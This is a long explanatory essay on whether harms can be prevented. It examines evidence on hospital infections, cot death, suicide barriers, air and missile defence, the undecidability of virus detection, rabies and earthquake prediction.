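For *Explaining Matching Michigan* (2013), Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues spent about 910 hours watching staff at work. Of the 17 participating units they visited, one transformed its practices, five stepped up existing efforts and 11 changed little. The Department of Health had been promoting nearly the same steps since 2007, and some staff saw the programme as one more order from the government. The background fall in infections was therefore probably due in part to hospitals adopting the Michigan measures by other routes. The English result is evidence against crediting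 the programme with the fall, but not against the idea that hospitals can prevent these infections.

Some of the fall may not have been real. Staff find these infections by testing a patient's blood, so a unit that tests less finds fewer. Chopra and Shojania suggested that doctors who believe they have made lines safer may stop suspecting them as a source of infection and order fewer tests, without meaning to cheat. Among 17 English units that allowed a check of their records, blood tests ranged from about 5 to 40 per 100 patient-days.

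The best evidence that the programme itself works comes from a 2012 trial by Jill Marsteller and colleagues, who randomly assigned 45 American intensive care units to start it immediately or later. The infection rate fell from 4.5 to 1.3 in the first group and from 2.7 to 2.2 in the second. The first group had more room to improve, but it also ended with the lower rate.

Nobody knows how low the rate could go, and hospitals can lose their progress. In the second half of 2020, when COVID-19 had overloaded many intensive care units, the rate in American hospitals was almost 50% higher than a year earlier.

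### Cot death and half a century of wrong advice

In 1972, the American Academy of Pediatrics advised its members that sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS), or cot death, could not be predicted and therefore could not be prevented. SIDS was then killing about 10,000 American babies a year, or three in every 1,000. The academy was partly trying to help doctors comfort parents, who often blamed themselves. The view lasted for years. In January 1988, *SIDS*, an article in the Jehovah's Witnesses' magazine *Awake!*, quoted a Dr Smialek as saying that SIDS was widely accepted as something parents had "no power to predict or prevent".

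Nobody could predict which baby would die, but it was a mistake to conclude that cot deaths could not be prevented. Researchers could compare how the babies who died had been sleeping with how other babies slept, and some had already done so. Teret and Teret found the same mistake in how people think about accidents.

In 1944 Abramson, a pathologist in New York State, noticed that about two-thirds of babies thought to have suffocated were lying face down, although most babies slept on their backs. Health officials began telling parents to avoid the position. The following year Woolley, a paediatrician, covered babies' faces with layers of blankets and found that the oxygen in the air they breathed fell only when he used a rubber sheet. He rejected the suffocation theory and objected that it made parents feel guilty. The campaign soon ended.

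The advice then reversed. *Infant sleeping position and the sudden infant death syndrome* (Gilbert, Salanti and colleagues, 2005) examined 83 books and pamphlets on baby care and found that some recommended front sleeping between 1943 and 1988. The American paediatrician Benjamin Spock favoured back sleeping in the 1955 edition of his guide and front sleeping in 1956. The guide sold about 50 million copies, according to *How to review and assess a systematic review and meta-analysis article*. Spock later justified the change by saying that a baby on its back was more likely to choke on vomit and might get a flattened head. Gilbert and colleagues concluded that the advice rested on untested theory.

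Gilbert and colleagues also pooled the studies of sleeping position in order of publication, to see when the danger would have become apparent. The two studies available by 1970, one from London and one from Northern Ireland, together suggested that babies who slept on their fronts were about 2.9 times as likely to die as those who slept on their backs. They estimated that a systematic review of the evidence at that time might have prevented more than 10,000 deaths in Britain, and at least 50,000 in Europe, the United States and Australasia.

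That is the most favourable reading of what doctors could have known. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.15 to 7.47, so the extra risk might have been small. In the London study, coroners recorded how the dead babies had been found, while health visitors recorded how the living ones slept, and the two records may not be comparable. Hardly anyone in medicine was pooling studies like this in 1970. But the evidence for putting babies on their fronts was weaker still. It consisted of arguments about vomit and head shape, so even two imperfect studies were a good reason to stop giving that advice.

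The advice to put babies to sleep on their fronts may have helped to hide the danger. Front sleeping appeared to multiply the risk of cot death by about 3 in studies from before the advice changed, and by about 7 in later ones. Gilbert and colleagues think the families most likely to follow health advice were also those whose babies were at lowest risk for other reasons. While doctors recommended front sleeping, these babies slept on their fronts, which made the position look safer than it was.

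### Back to sleep

Larger studies in the late 1980s convinced most doctors that sleeping on the front raised the risk of cot death. In Avon, in south-west England, 93% of the babies who had died slept on their fronts, compared with 58% of other babies. Britain started its "Back to Sleep" campaign in 1991. The American Academy of Pediatrics recommended in 1992 that babies sleep on their backs or sides, and a national campaign followed in 1994, according to the Georgia Department of Public Health. The academy stopped recommending the side position in 2005.

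The Lullaby Trust's *Sleeping Position* (2026) reports that British cot deaths fell from 2 per 1,000 births in 1989 to 0.68 after the Avon results came out, and to 0.5 in the decade after the campaign. Cot deaths fell by 50% to 70% in many countries. Local publicity had persuaded some parents before the national campaigns began, so the campaigns do not account for the whole decline.

These are before-and-after figures too, but a rough calculation shows that the fall was about the right size. If a share *p* of babies sleep on their fronts, and this multiplies their risk by *r*, the share of deaths that would disappear if none of them did is:

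*p*(*r* − 1) / (1 + *p*(*r* − 1))

With Avon's 58%, the answer is 54% if the risk is three times as high and 78% if it is seven times as high. Deaths also fell in one country after another as each changed its advice, so an unrelated trend could explain the falls only if it followed the same timetable.

Changes in how doctors classify deaths make the fall in SIDS deaths look larger than it was, at least in the United States. A death is classed as SIDS only when an investigation finds no other cause, and American officials have become more willing to record suffocation or an unknown cause instead. The American Academy of Pediatrics acknowledged in *The changing concept of sudden infant death syndrome* (2005) that this might explain some of the recent decrease. Its *SIDS and other sleep-related infant deaths* (2011) reported that the decline had levelled off while other sleep-related deaths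 had risen. Between 1990 and 2020, the American SIDS rate fell by about 70%, but the rate for all sudden unexpected infant deaths fell by only about 40%. Most of that 40% fall came in the 1990s, soon after the advice changed.

British figures also vary with which deaths are counted. Patient.info, a medical reference site, gives a SIDS rate of 0.16 per 1,000 births for 2019, about half the Lullaby Trust's figure of 0.3 for recent years. But SIDS made up only 59% of unexplained infant deaths in 2019. Counting all of them gives a rate of about 0.27, so the two sources roughly agree.

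The harms Spock worried about turned out to be minor. In a study of 111 newborns, those on their backs still brought up milk, but none had serious trouble breathing as a result. Sleeping on the back roughly doubles the risk of a flat patch on the head, which is usually harmless and fades.

About 3,700 American babies still died suddenly and unexpectedly in 2022, including 1,529 whose deaths doctors attributed to SIDS, according to *Awareness Regarding an Infant's Sleep Environment and Safe Sleep Practices*. *Nonsupine Sleep Position Among US Infants* (Ding, Peng and colleagues, 2024) reports that about a fifth of American mothers don't put their babies to sleep on their backs. Yet many babies die on their backs, and nobody fully understands why. Patient.info still says that SIDS "cannot be prevented". This is true in the sense that no parent can be certain of preventing it, but deaths have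 fallen by more than half since 1989.

### Would people find another way?

Opponents of a suicide barrier on San Francisco's Golden Gate Bridge argued for years that stopping someone at one place or time only changes where or when they die. This argument closely fits Hirschman's futility thesis. In 1978 the psychologist Richard Seiden pointed out that nobody had tested it. It was more a popular objection than a professional finding, and it has remained popular. In a national survey that Matthew Miller and colleagues published in 2006, 34% of Americans thought a barrier there would not have saved anyone in the long run, and another 40% thought most of those who jumped would have died anyway.

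Psychiatrists made a more cautious claim about treatment. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Postcrisis Suicide Prevention*, published in 2001, said that no randomised trial had yet found a treatment that significantly reduced suicide. In the new trial, Jerome Motto and Alan Bostrom sent short, friendly letters several times a year to half of 843 patients who had declined further care after leaving hospital. Significantly fewer people in that group died by suicide in the first two years, although the difference later faded and similar trials since have had mixed results.

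Suppose that a barrier stops *n* people from dying at one place, and that a share *s* of them later die by suicide anyway. It then saves:

*n*(1 − *s*)

Barriers are futile only if *s* is close to one. Seiden estimated *s* by tracing 515 people whom police and others had stopped at the bridge between 1937 and 1971. About 6% later died by suicide, or about 10% if some of the deaths recorded as accidents were suicides.

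The people whom others stopped may have been less determined than those who died, so their outcomes may not apply to everyone a barrier would stop. Seiden also followed some of them for only a few years. *Completed Suicide After a Suicide Attempt* followed survivors of an earlier attempt for 37 years and found that suicides continued throughout. A common estimate is that 10% to 15% of people who survive an attempt eventually die by suicide. Their risk is far above average and they need long-term help, but even the higher figure means that about 85% do not die by suicide.

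Household gas in Britain used to be poisonous, and in 1963 it accounted for about 41% of suicides in England and Wales. The gas industry then switched to other sources of gas, mainly because they were cheaper, and by the mid-1970s household gas was no longer poisonous. In 1976, Norman Kreitman described the resulting fall in suicides. Ronald Clarke and Pat Mayhew later calculated that the annual total had dropped from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, while suicides were increasing in most other European countries.

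Suicides involving gas fell by 2,345 over those years, and all other suicides rose by 324. If the whole rise was due to people switching methods, *s* was about 0.14. This is a net figure, so more people must have switched if other suicides would otherwise have fallen for unrelated reasons. Better medical care and the new Samaritans helpline might explain the fall in gas suicides, but either should also have reduced other suicides, which did not fall. Kreitman did find signs of substitution in some groups, particularly younger men.

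### Barriers on bridges

Studies of bridge barriers test the claim most directly. *Interventions to reduce suicides at suicide hotspots*, a 2013 review, covered nine studies of barriers at bridges and other sites. In all nine, deaths fell after a barrier went up or rose after one was removed. Because researchers may be less likely to publish disappointing results, *Comparing Different Suicide Prevention Measures at Bridges and Buildings* examined every Swiss site with a high number of deaths, including those with weak safeguards. Deaths fell by about 72%, compared with 86% in an earlier analysis of published studies. Suicides of this kind were also falling across Switzerland, which may explain part of the drop.

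A drop in suicides at one bridge does not show that lives were saved if people went to another. In 2010, Mark Sinyor and Anthony Levitt reported that suicides at one Toronto bridge had stopped after it got a barrier, but that deaths at other bridges had risen and the city's total for suicides of this kind had not changed. This looked like good evidence that the barrier was futile. In 2017, with 11 years of data, Sinyor and colleagues found that deaths from all of the city's bridges had fallen by about a third, with no matching rise in other suicides. They thought that news coverage of the barrier and the bridge had contributed to the earlier increase at other bridges.

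Melbourne's West Gate Bridge had no suicides in the nearly 12 years after it got a barrier, according to *Structural intervention at one bridge decreases the overall jumping suicide rate*. Jumping suicides did not change at sites other than bridges, but fell by 69% at other bridges in the state of Victoria. The fall at other bridges is evidence that the barrier did not simply shift suicides there. But a barrier on one bridge does not physically protect people on another, so something else probably also contributed to the 65% fall across the state. The study compared only jumping suicides, so it could not show whether some people had died in other ways.

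*Effectiveness of physical barriers to prevent suicide by jumping from high-risk bridges* reports that most studies that looked for substitution found no significant amount of it. But the number of deaths at any one bridge is small, so a modest increase elsewhere would be easy to miss. There is less evidence for cliffs than for bridges. *Cost-effectiveness of Installing Barriers at Bridge and Cliff Sites for Suicide Prevention* found only three studies of cliffs. Deaths fell in each, but the combined effect was uncertain.

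Barriers can be worth building even if the sceptics are largely right that people who are stopped will try elsewhere. One economic analysis of the Golden Gate Bridge assumed that everybody stopped by a barrier would do so. Under that assumption, the barrier would still save lives at a reasonable cost, because many people would survive the later attempt. The bridge got a steel net around the end of 2023, about 45 years after Seiden's paper, and deaths there fell by about three-quarters in the first year. Suicide still kills more than 700,000 people a year worldwide, most of them in places where no barrier could help.

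## Can defences hold against an attacker who adapts?

A military planner or a malware writer looks for gaps in a defence and tries again after failing. No one plans a car crash or a hospital infection in this way, and most people stopped by a bridge barrier did not find another way to die. A British politician in 1932, a software engineer in 1985 and a computer scientist in 1987 each argued that no defence was certain to stop an attacker who adapts. All three were largely right, but how much this mattered depended on the damage one successful attack could do.

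### "The bomber will always get through"

At the end of a House of Commons debate on disarmament on 10 November 1932, Stanley Baldwin told "the man in the street" that no power on earth could protect him from bombs, because "the bomber will always get through" (Baldwin, 1932, *A Fear for the Future*). Baldwin led the largest party in the coalition government, though he was not prime minister at the time, as the history blog Airminded (2007) points out.

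He argued that bombers would be too hard to find. They would fly at 20,000 feet or higher, so the defenders of a town would have to divide the sky around it into sectors of between 10 and several hundred cubic miles. He asked the House to imagine 100 cubic miles of cloud and fog and work out how many fighters it would take to have much chance of catching a few bombers there. "It cannot be done," he said, adding that no expert in Europe would say it could. He said the only defence was to kill "more women and children more quickly than the enemy".

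Baldwin's speech combined a weak claim with two strong ones. The weak claim was that some bombers will get through, which means only that safety is not guaranteed. The strong ones were that nothing can protect a town, which comes close to a claim of impossibility, and a forecast that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. Baldwin still called for action. He wanted governments to abolish their air forces, if they could also find a way to control civil aircraft, which could carry bombs too, and he said that Britain was quietly taking precautions.

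In 1932 he had good reason to think the search hopeless. Many new bombers were about as fast as the fighters that would have to catch them, and the defenders' best warning devices were large concrete dishes that picked up engine noise a few minutes before the aircraft arrived.

### Radar by day, and the raids by night

In February 1935, British scientists used a receiver on the ground to detect an aircraft from the BBC radio waves it reflected. By the summer of 1940, a chain of radar stations could spot high-flying formations 80 miles away or more.

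Radar alone would have given the pilots a mass of conflicting reports. Each station telephoned its readings to a filter room at Fighter Command headquarters, where staff compared them and worked out a single track for each raid. They passed the tracks to regional operations rooms, where controllers told the pilots by radio where to fly. Volunteer observers followed the raiders by eye once they crossed the coast, because the radar stations faced out to sea. Fighters no longer had to search the clouds for bombers and could wait on the ground until a raid was coming. The new Hurricanes and Spitfires were also faster than the bombers.

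Bombers still got through in daylight, but Germany could not keep paying the price. It lost nearly 2,000 aircraft of all types between July and October 1940, and Britain lost more than 1,700. By October, the Germans had moved most of their bombing to the night. A defence can succeed in this way while stopping only a small share of each raid. If an air force loses 10% of its bombers every time it attacks, the share left after ten raids is:

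0.9^10 ≈ 0.35

At night, Baldwin's argument still held, because the radar stations could not guide pilots close enough to see a bomber in the dark. On 14 November 1940, about 450 bombers attacked Coventry and killed more than 500 people, and the defenders shot down one aircraft. The Blitz lasted until May 1941 and killed at least 40,000 civilians, most of them in night raids. The defence improved once engineers had built a radar small enough to fit in a fighter. British night fighters claimed three bombers in January 1941 and nearly 100 in May. Germany then sent most of its bombers east to attack the Soviet Union, so nobody knows how the contest would have continued.

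Even the night raids did far less harm than people had expected. In 1937, British planners feared that bombing would kill 600,000 people in the first two months of a war. It killed about 60,000 British civilians during the entire Second World War. The planners had greatly overestimated how many people each ton of bombs would kill. Shelters and evacuation also reduced the harm from bombers that got through, although Baldwin had treated interception as the only protection.

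### When one arrival is enough

In June 1944, Germany began launching V-1s, small pilotless aircraft that each carried about a ton of explosive. Time's *The Score for Robots* reported figures from Duncan Sandys, who led the defence. In 80 days, Germany launched about 8,000 V-1s. Fighters brought down about 1,900 and anti-aircraft guns about 1,500, while 2,300 reached their targets and killed 5,817 people. The leakage, meaning the share of attacks that get past a defence, was therefore about 29%, and each V-1 that got through killed an average of 2.5 people.

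The gunners improved quickly as they received better radar and shells that exploded when they came near an aircraft. On 28 August, the defenders shot down 97 of the 101 V-1s that approached England. Germany's next weapon, the V-2 rocket, was too fast to intercept. More than 1,000 hit Britain and killed about 2,700 people. This was fewer than the V-1s had killed, because each V-2 was expensive and carried only a ton of explosive.

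In *Implications for Military Policy*, Brodie (1946) explained why the atomic bomb changed this. Until then, an air force could destroy a country's cities only through a long campaign, which gave the defenders time to wear it down. Now a few aircraft at extreme altitude could destroy a city in one raid. On 28 August 1944, the defence's best day against the V-1, it stopped 96% of the missiles and four reached London. If those four had carried atomic bombs, that success rate would not have saved the city.

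Suppose that an enemy sends *n* weapons, and that each has a chance *q* of getting through, independently of the others. The chance that the defence stops them all is:

(1 − *q*)^*n*

With a leakage of 4%, the defenders would have less than a 2% chance of stopping all 100 weapons. To raise that chance to 90%, they would have to cut the leakage to about 0.1%.

Brodie expected no such defence and turned to prevention. He wrote that the main purpose of armed forces had been to win wars, but from now on it had to be to avert them, by ensuring that any attacker would suffer an atomic attack in return. Even without certainty, a good chance of retaliation would make victory not worth having. This was a grimmer version of Baldwin's remark about offence. It also took advantage of leakage, since a country needed only a few of its own bombers to get through.

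### Parnas and the shield nobody could test

In March 1983, President Reagan asked scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The resulting programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative or "Star Wars", was meant to shoot down thousands of Soviet warheads with computer-controlled weapons in orbit and on the ground. David Parnas, who had worked for years on software for military aircraft, joined a panel that advised the programme on computing, but resigned in June 1985. He told The New York Times (1985) that he did not object to weapons development in general.

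*Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) began with the difference between software and older kinds of engineering. In an analogue device such as an amplifier, a small change in the input causes a small change in the output, so an engineer who has checked a few settings can trust the ones in between. A large program has an enormous number of separate states, and a tiny change in the input can send it down a path nobody has examined. Programmers therefore come to trust software mainly by testing, using and repairing it.

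He then argued that a missile shield would rule out each of these. Software that aims weapons has to make assumptions about the targets, but the enemy would design the missiles and decoys and could change them on the day of the battle. The enemy would also attack the shield itself, so nobody could predict which sensors, weapons and communication links would still work. Engineers could build software that survives the loss of some parts, but Parnas had seen this succeed only where failures were predictable, rare and independent, the system had spare capacity, and a late answer did no lasting harm.

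Nobody could test the shield realistically either, because a full test would have needed a nuclear attack. Even minor changes to a military aircraft's software required ground tests and then flight tests, under conditions close to those of battle, and faults still turned up in combat.

Finally, a nuclear war would be over in an hour or so, before anyone could find a fault in the software, let alone correct it. The armed forces often repaired other software in the field. Programmers flew out to Navy ships by helicopter, and in Vietnam they left debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that carried the computers.

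Parnas concluded that people would "never be able to believe, with any confidence" that they had succeeded. His conclusion left open the possibility that the shield would happen to work the first time. But a government that could not trust its shield would still need its own missiles, so nuclear weapons would not be obsolete.

The failure of a much simpler system later illustrated his point. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an American Patriot missile battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, had been running for about 100 hours without a restart. A small rounding error in its clock had grown until the software looked for an incoming missile in the wrong part of the sky. The battery did not fire, and the missile killed 28 American soldiers the day before corrected software arrived.

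### Building a shield that tolerates mistakes

The computer scientist John McCarthy, in his notes *Computing for SDI* (1985), replied that no law of computer science prevented people from verifying even the most complex programs. That was true, but Parnas had not relied on such a law. Proving that a program meets its specification is also of little use if the specification is wrong about the enemy's decoys.

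The Eastport Study Group, the panel that Parnas had left, gave a better answer in *Summer Study 1985* (1985). It agreed with him that software of this size would contain errors and that nobody could test the whole shield short of war. It also judged the contractors' designs infeasible. But it believed that adequate software was possible within several years if engineers designed the rest of the shield to make the programming easier.

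The contractors wanted a tightly coordinated system in which every part shared information about every target. The panel proposed small battle groups of satellites that would mostly act on their own. In its simulations, satellites that chose their own targets while enemy missiles were still climbing needed only about 20% more shots than a perfectly coordinated force. An error in one group would not spread to the others. Engineers could also test a single group and infer how the rest would perform, as planners already did with offensive missiles. If 16 of 20 test missiles hit their targets, planners expected about 80% of the force to do so in a war. Groups from different manufacturers would be unlikely to share faults.

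This is a good reply to ordinary bugs, because it makes failures more nearly independent. It is less convincing about failures that the enemy causes. A decoy that fools one group would probably fool every group with similar sensors, and such correlated failures would make tests of single groups misleading. The panel also admitted that the groups would need to coordinate while the warheads were coasting through space, and that engineers would have to rely on simulations to test the coordination software.

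An enemy could also adapt in simpler ways, such as launching all its missiles from one place. Weapons in low orbit are spread around the whole Earth, so most are out of range at any moment. The panel calculated that only about 2.5% of them could fire at missiles from a single launch area as they climbed.

The two sides also judged the shield by different standards. Parnas took Reagan's goal literally. The panel did not expect the first versions to be "near-perfect" and thought they would be useful if they made Soviet planners less sure that an attack would succeed. A shield that let many missiles through could do that, so both sides could be right by their own standards.

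### Missile defence in 2025 and 2026

The United States never built Reagan's shield. The Heritage Foundation's *Missile Defense for the 21st Century*, which favours missile defence, acknowledges that the country has no way to hit missiles as they climb and only an extremely limited ability to stop advanced Russian or Chinese missiles later in flight. It blames much of this on changing priorities and unreliable funding. According to Trachtenberg's *Defending America* (2025), when the United States withdrew from the treaty limiting such defences, it aimed only to stop a small attack from a country such as North Korea, and later governments largely kept to this policy. The lack of a large shield is therefore weak evidence that nobody could build one.

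The small system that does exist has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California. In the US Missile Defense Agency's flight tests between 1999 and the end of 2023, interceptors hit the target in 12 of about 20 attempts. The tests were easier than a real attack because the crews generally knew roughly when the target would come.

Operators can improve the odds by firing several interceptors at each warhead. If each interceptor has a 60% chance of hitting and the misses are independent, the chance that four all miss is 0.4^4, or about 2.6%. Against ten warheads, the chance of stopping them all is about 77%, and the attempt would use 40 of the 44 interceptors. The extra shots don't help if a decoy draws off all four interceptors.

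An independent panel of physicists examined the problem in the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025). According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome*, the physicists judged that the system could not be expected to become reliable within 15 years against more than the simplest attacks by a few relatively unsophisticated missiles. Their reasons included its weakness against countermeasures and the cost of expanding it. Laura Grego of the Union of Concerned Scientists co-chaired the panel, so the two organisations are not entirely separate, but the panel also included scientists from the Los Alamos and Livermore nuclear weapons laboratories.

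In January 2025, President Trump ordered a much larger system, now called Golden Dome, to defend the country against Russian and Chinese missiles as well. Collins, the director of the Missile Defense Agency, told the Senate in a statement that adversaries had significantly improved their long-range weapons over the past decade, and that China was developing nuclear-armed gliders that fly at more than five times the speed of sound.

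Supporters of Golden Dome often point to Israel. Its Iron Dome system reportedly stops 80% to 90% of the short-range rockets it engages, and its crews have had years of real attacks in which to find and fix mistakes. In June 2025, Iran fired about 550 larger ballistic missiles at Israel. Israel said it stopped 86% of those it tried to intercept. The missiles that got through killed about 30 people, but they would have caused a catastrophe if they had carried nuclear warheads.

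### The program that asks the detector

A computer virus is a program that copies itself into other programs. Fred Cohen, a computer scientist, wrote one as an experiment in November 1983 and released it, with permission, on a shared university computer. In each of five trials, it gave him complete control of the machine within an hour. Cohen then proved in *Computer Viruses* (1987) that no program can correctly determine, for every program it examines, whether that program is a virus.

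The proof assumes that a perfect detector exists and shows that this leads to a contradiction. Call the detector *D*. It reads any program and always answers, correctly, either "virus" or "not a virus". An attacker can then write a program, *C*, that works as follows:

1. Run *D* on *C* itself.
2. If *D* answers "virus", do nothing.
3. If *D* answers "not a virus", infect another program.

If *D* classifies *C* as a virus, *C* never infects anything, so *C* is not a virus and *D* is wrong. If *D* classifies *C* as not a virus, *C* infects another program, so *D* is wrong again. The only assumption was that *D* exists, so no such detector can exist.

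A second proof shows that a detector would still be imperfect even if it rejected every program that contains a copy of the detector. Evans's *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* explains this proof for non-specialists. For any program *P*, one can write a new program that first runs *P* on temporary copies of the computer's files, so that *P* can do no lasting harm, and then infects a real file. The new program reaches the infection only if *P* eventually stops. A perfect virus detector could therefore determine whether any program stops, which Turing had proved impossible in 1936.

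Cohen also proved that no program can always tell whether two programs are versions of the same virus. This matters because some viruses rewrite their own code each time they spread. *Metamorphism* (2026), a mathematical study of such viruses, restates both results, which have held since the 1980s.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem does not establish how often a detector must be wrong. A detector can catch every virus by flagging every program, or avoid all false alarms by flagging none, and real products fall somewhere in between. Cohen suggested that people might accept some missed viruses and some false alarms in order to catch a large number of viruses.

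He also showed that a defender can build a detector for any particular virus, but that whatever detector the defender uses, an attacker can write a virus that escapes it. One of his viruses marked infected files with the line "1234567", so a detector could find it by looking for that line. An attacker who knew this could change the line to "123456".

The proof also applies to general-purpose computers with unlimited memory. Real computers have finite memory, so in principle someone could run a program until it stopped or returned to an earlier state, from which it would repeat itself for ever. Evans notes that this is useless in practice. A computer with 16 kilobytes of memory has 2^131,072 possible states, a number with almost 40,000 digits.

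Restricting what a computer can do is more useful. Cohen pointed out that a virus cannot spread between systems that share nothing, and that dividing a system into closed compartments confines each infection to one of them. This approach, called containment, works without detecting the virus, but it stops people from sharing programs freely, which Cohen thought unacceptable for most users. Phones now use a milder version, in which each app runs in its own compartment and normally cannot alter the others.

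A guard can also monitor a program as it runs and block it when it tries to change another program. The contradictory program *C* cannot defeat such a guard, because the guard does not have to predict anything. Evans sees no theoretical reason why this method could not be perfect, if someone can define exactly what to forbid. Cohen had already noticed that this is hard to define. A compiler, which turns a programmer's text into a working program, meets his definition of a virus when it produces a new version of itself. A guard that blocked all such activity would also block legitimate work.

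Finally, people can limit the damage. On the computers Cohen measured, a few users accounted for most of the sharing. He suggested simple changes, such as giving administrators separate accounts for everyday work, and expected them to slow an infection by several orders of magnitude.

### What happened to malware

Cohen feared that a virus spreading through the world's computers could stop most computer use for a significant time. No attack has yet done that, but several have caused serious harm. In May 2017, the WannaCry worm locked the files on more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and demanded payment to release them. It disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts and led to an estimated 19,000 cancelled appointments. Two months earlier, Microsoft had released an update that blocked the worm's method of spreading on computers that installed it. A security researcher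 stopped most of the spread within hours by registering a web address that the worm checked before it attacked.

Good antivirus programs now routinely block more than 99% of the samples in independent tests. Attackers respond by producing new versions. AV-TEST, a German testing laboratory, registers about 450,000 new malicious or unwanted programs every day, so a detector that missed one in a thousand would still miss 450 a day.

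Nobody has a consistent count of the total harm over the decades, and a raw total would mean little because the number of computers has grown so much. Ransomware, which locks or steals files for money, does much of the damage today. The firm Chainalysis traced about $1.25 billion in ransom payments in 2023 and about $814 million in 2024, when more victims refused to pay. Backups make it easier to refuse, but they don't help against a threat to publish stolen files.

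Ransom payments are also only a small part of the harm. In June 2024, an attack on a company that ran blood tests for London hospitals delayed more than 10,000 appointments, and one hospital trust later found that a long wait for a test result had contributed to a patient's death. An attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover in 2025 stopped production for about five weeks and cost the British economy an estimated £1.9 billion. Ransomware is still a major criminal business in 2026.

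### How much leakage is tolerable?

No defence in these cases stopped everything, but some protected people well and others would have been nearly useless. The difference depends on three quantities: the number of attacks *n*, the leakage *q*, and the average harm *h* from each attack that gets through. The expected harm is:

*n* × *q* × *h*

| Attack | Leakage | Typical harm from one arrival | Was the leakage tolerable? |
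|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight bombers, 1940 | Most of each raid | Part of a street | Yes, because the attackers could not sustain their losses |
| V-1s, 1944 | About 29% | 2.5 deaths | Yes, though thousands died |
| Short-range rockets at Israel | Reportedly 10–20% | Usually no deaths | Mostly |
| Nuclear missiles | About 40% per interceptor in tests | A city | No |
| Malware | Under 1% in many product tests | From nothing to billions of pounds | Usually, but not for badly prepared victims |

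The V-1 figures show how much *h* matters. With 8,000 launches and 2.5 deaths per arrival, 29% leakage meant about 5,800 deaths. If each arrival had killed 100,000 people, the defenders would have had to cut leakage to about 7 in a million to keep deaths that low.

An attacker who adapts can raise *q*, *n* or *h*. Germany raised *q* by flying at night, malware authors raise *n* by copying their programs at almost no cost, and nuclear weapons raised *h* so much that almost no attacks could be allowed through. Defenders who can't reduce *q* any further can still try to reduce *h*, as Britain did with air-raid shelters and as companies do with backups and separate networks. Brodie doubted that shelters would work against a nuclear attack on a city, and he thought evacuation would be almost as difficult.

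## Which claims of impossibility have held up, and which promises of mitigation failed?

Brodie's doubts about defending cities against nuclear attack have held up, and so has Candau's view that eradicating malaria was beyond the means available. After decades of effort, it is also still true that doctors cannot reliably save people who have symptoms of rabies and that seismologists cannot predict earthquakes. But each of these claims concerns only one stage of the harm, and people have found measures that work at another. Optimists have also been badly wrong, as when oil companies told American regulators before 2010 that they could handle an enormous spill at sea.

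### Rabies before and after the first symptom

People usually catch rabies from the bite of an infected dog. The virus travels along the nerves to the brain and normally causes no illness until it gets there. Among the 1,542 patients in *Characteristics, Post-exposure prophylaxis usage, and clinical features of Chinese human rabies cases*, the median time from exposure to the first symptoms was 72 days. Patients then become agitated, and trying to drink can set off painful throat spasms. In a Philippine study, *Puppies as the primary causal animal for human rabies cases*, 98.3% of patients died within 48 hours of admission to hospital.

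The review *Lyssaviruses and rabies* puts the death rate from rabies after diagnosis above 99.9%. *Human Rabies Treatment* (Lacy, Phasuk and Scholand, 2024) reports that most experts advise against intensive treatment because it is expensive and probably futile, and that doctors usually try only to ease the patient's suffering. Treatment is difficult partly because several drugs that work against the virus in a laboratory dish do not reach the brain in large enough amounts.

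In 2004, a teenage girl in Wisconsin developed rabies after a bat bit her. Doctors in Milwaukee put her into a coma and gave her antiviral drugs, hoping to protect her brain until her immune system cleared the virus. She survived, with some lasting neurological effects. *Novel Approaches to the Prevention and Treatment of Rabies* counts five earlier survivors, but all had received a vaccine before their symptoms began.

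Other doctors then tried the same treatment, now called the Milwaukee protocol. Lacy and colleagues report at least 53 failures and say that nobody has effectively reproduced the first success. But *Comparing clinical protocols for the treatment of human rabies* lists 39 patients who received the protocol or a Brazilian version of it, of whom 11 survived. A survival rate of 28% would be a huge advance, but it may be inflated because doctors are more likely to publish a report about a survivor than about another death. Vaccination may also explain some of the recoveries. *Two Decades of Human Rabies in Brazil* notes that the first Brazilian survivor had started vaccination within four days of exposure.

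The coma may not even have saved the girl in Wisconsin. Patients do better if they caught the virus from an American bat, or if they have antibodies against it in the first week of illness, and both were true of her. A trial could settle the question, but no doctor could ethically withhold a possible cure from patients who would otherwise almost certainly die.

Rabies can still be prevented after a bite if treatment begins before symptoms do. Louis Pasteur first vaccinated a bitten child in 1885. Vaccination works at this stage because the virus travels to the brain slowly enough for the body to make antibodies first. Doctors now wash the wound, inject ready-made antibodies around it if they have them, and give several doses of vaccine.

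A patient who stays well after this treatment proves little, because only about one in five people bitten by a rabid dog would develop rabies without it. Groups of patients are better evidence. In 1976, Mahmoud Bahmanyar and colleagues reported on 45 people in Iran whom rabid dogs and wolves had bitten severely. All 45 received antibodies and a new vaccine, and none developed rabies. If each had a 20% risk without treatment, the chance that all of them would have escaped anyway is:

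0.8^45 ≈ 0.00004

Prompt, complete treatment after exposure to rabies very rarely fails. Most people who die of rabies got the vaccine too late or never got it. Brazil recorded 57 cases between 2007 and 2025, and at least 27 of those patients had no treatment after exposure. Those who did get it waited about 31 days on average, while symptoms took about 39 days to appear.

Rabies still kills an estimated 59,000 people a year, mostly in Asia and Africa, where many people live far from a clinic that has the vaccine. Vaccinating dogs would prevent most of these deaths. A cure might still come. Lacy and colleagues describe an experiment in which a single dose of an antibody reversed the signs of disease in animals infected with a related virus.

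### Earthquakes without warning

In March 1997, Geller, Jackson and colleagues argued in *Earthquakes Cannot Be Predicted* that nobody could predict earthquakes. They defined a prediction as a statement of a future earthquake's time, place and magnitude, within stated limits, that is accurate and reliable enough to justify the cost of acting on it.

A large earthquake starts as a small slip on a fault. The first argument, a physical one, was that any small slip has some chance of growing into a large one. The distribution of earthquake sizes supports this, because it follows a smooth curve with no gap between small and large earthquakes, except perhaps at the very top. Whether a slip keeps growing depends on details of the rock over a large volume, and nobody can measure them all.

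The second reason was the poor record of warning signs. Researchers had reported thousands of signs, from changes in well water to odd animal behaviour, but had usually noticed them only after the earthquake. A group of prediction researchers invited colleagues to nominate the best candidates and received 31, none of which fully met the group's criteria.

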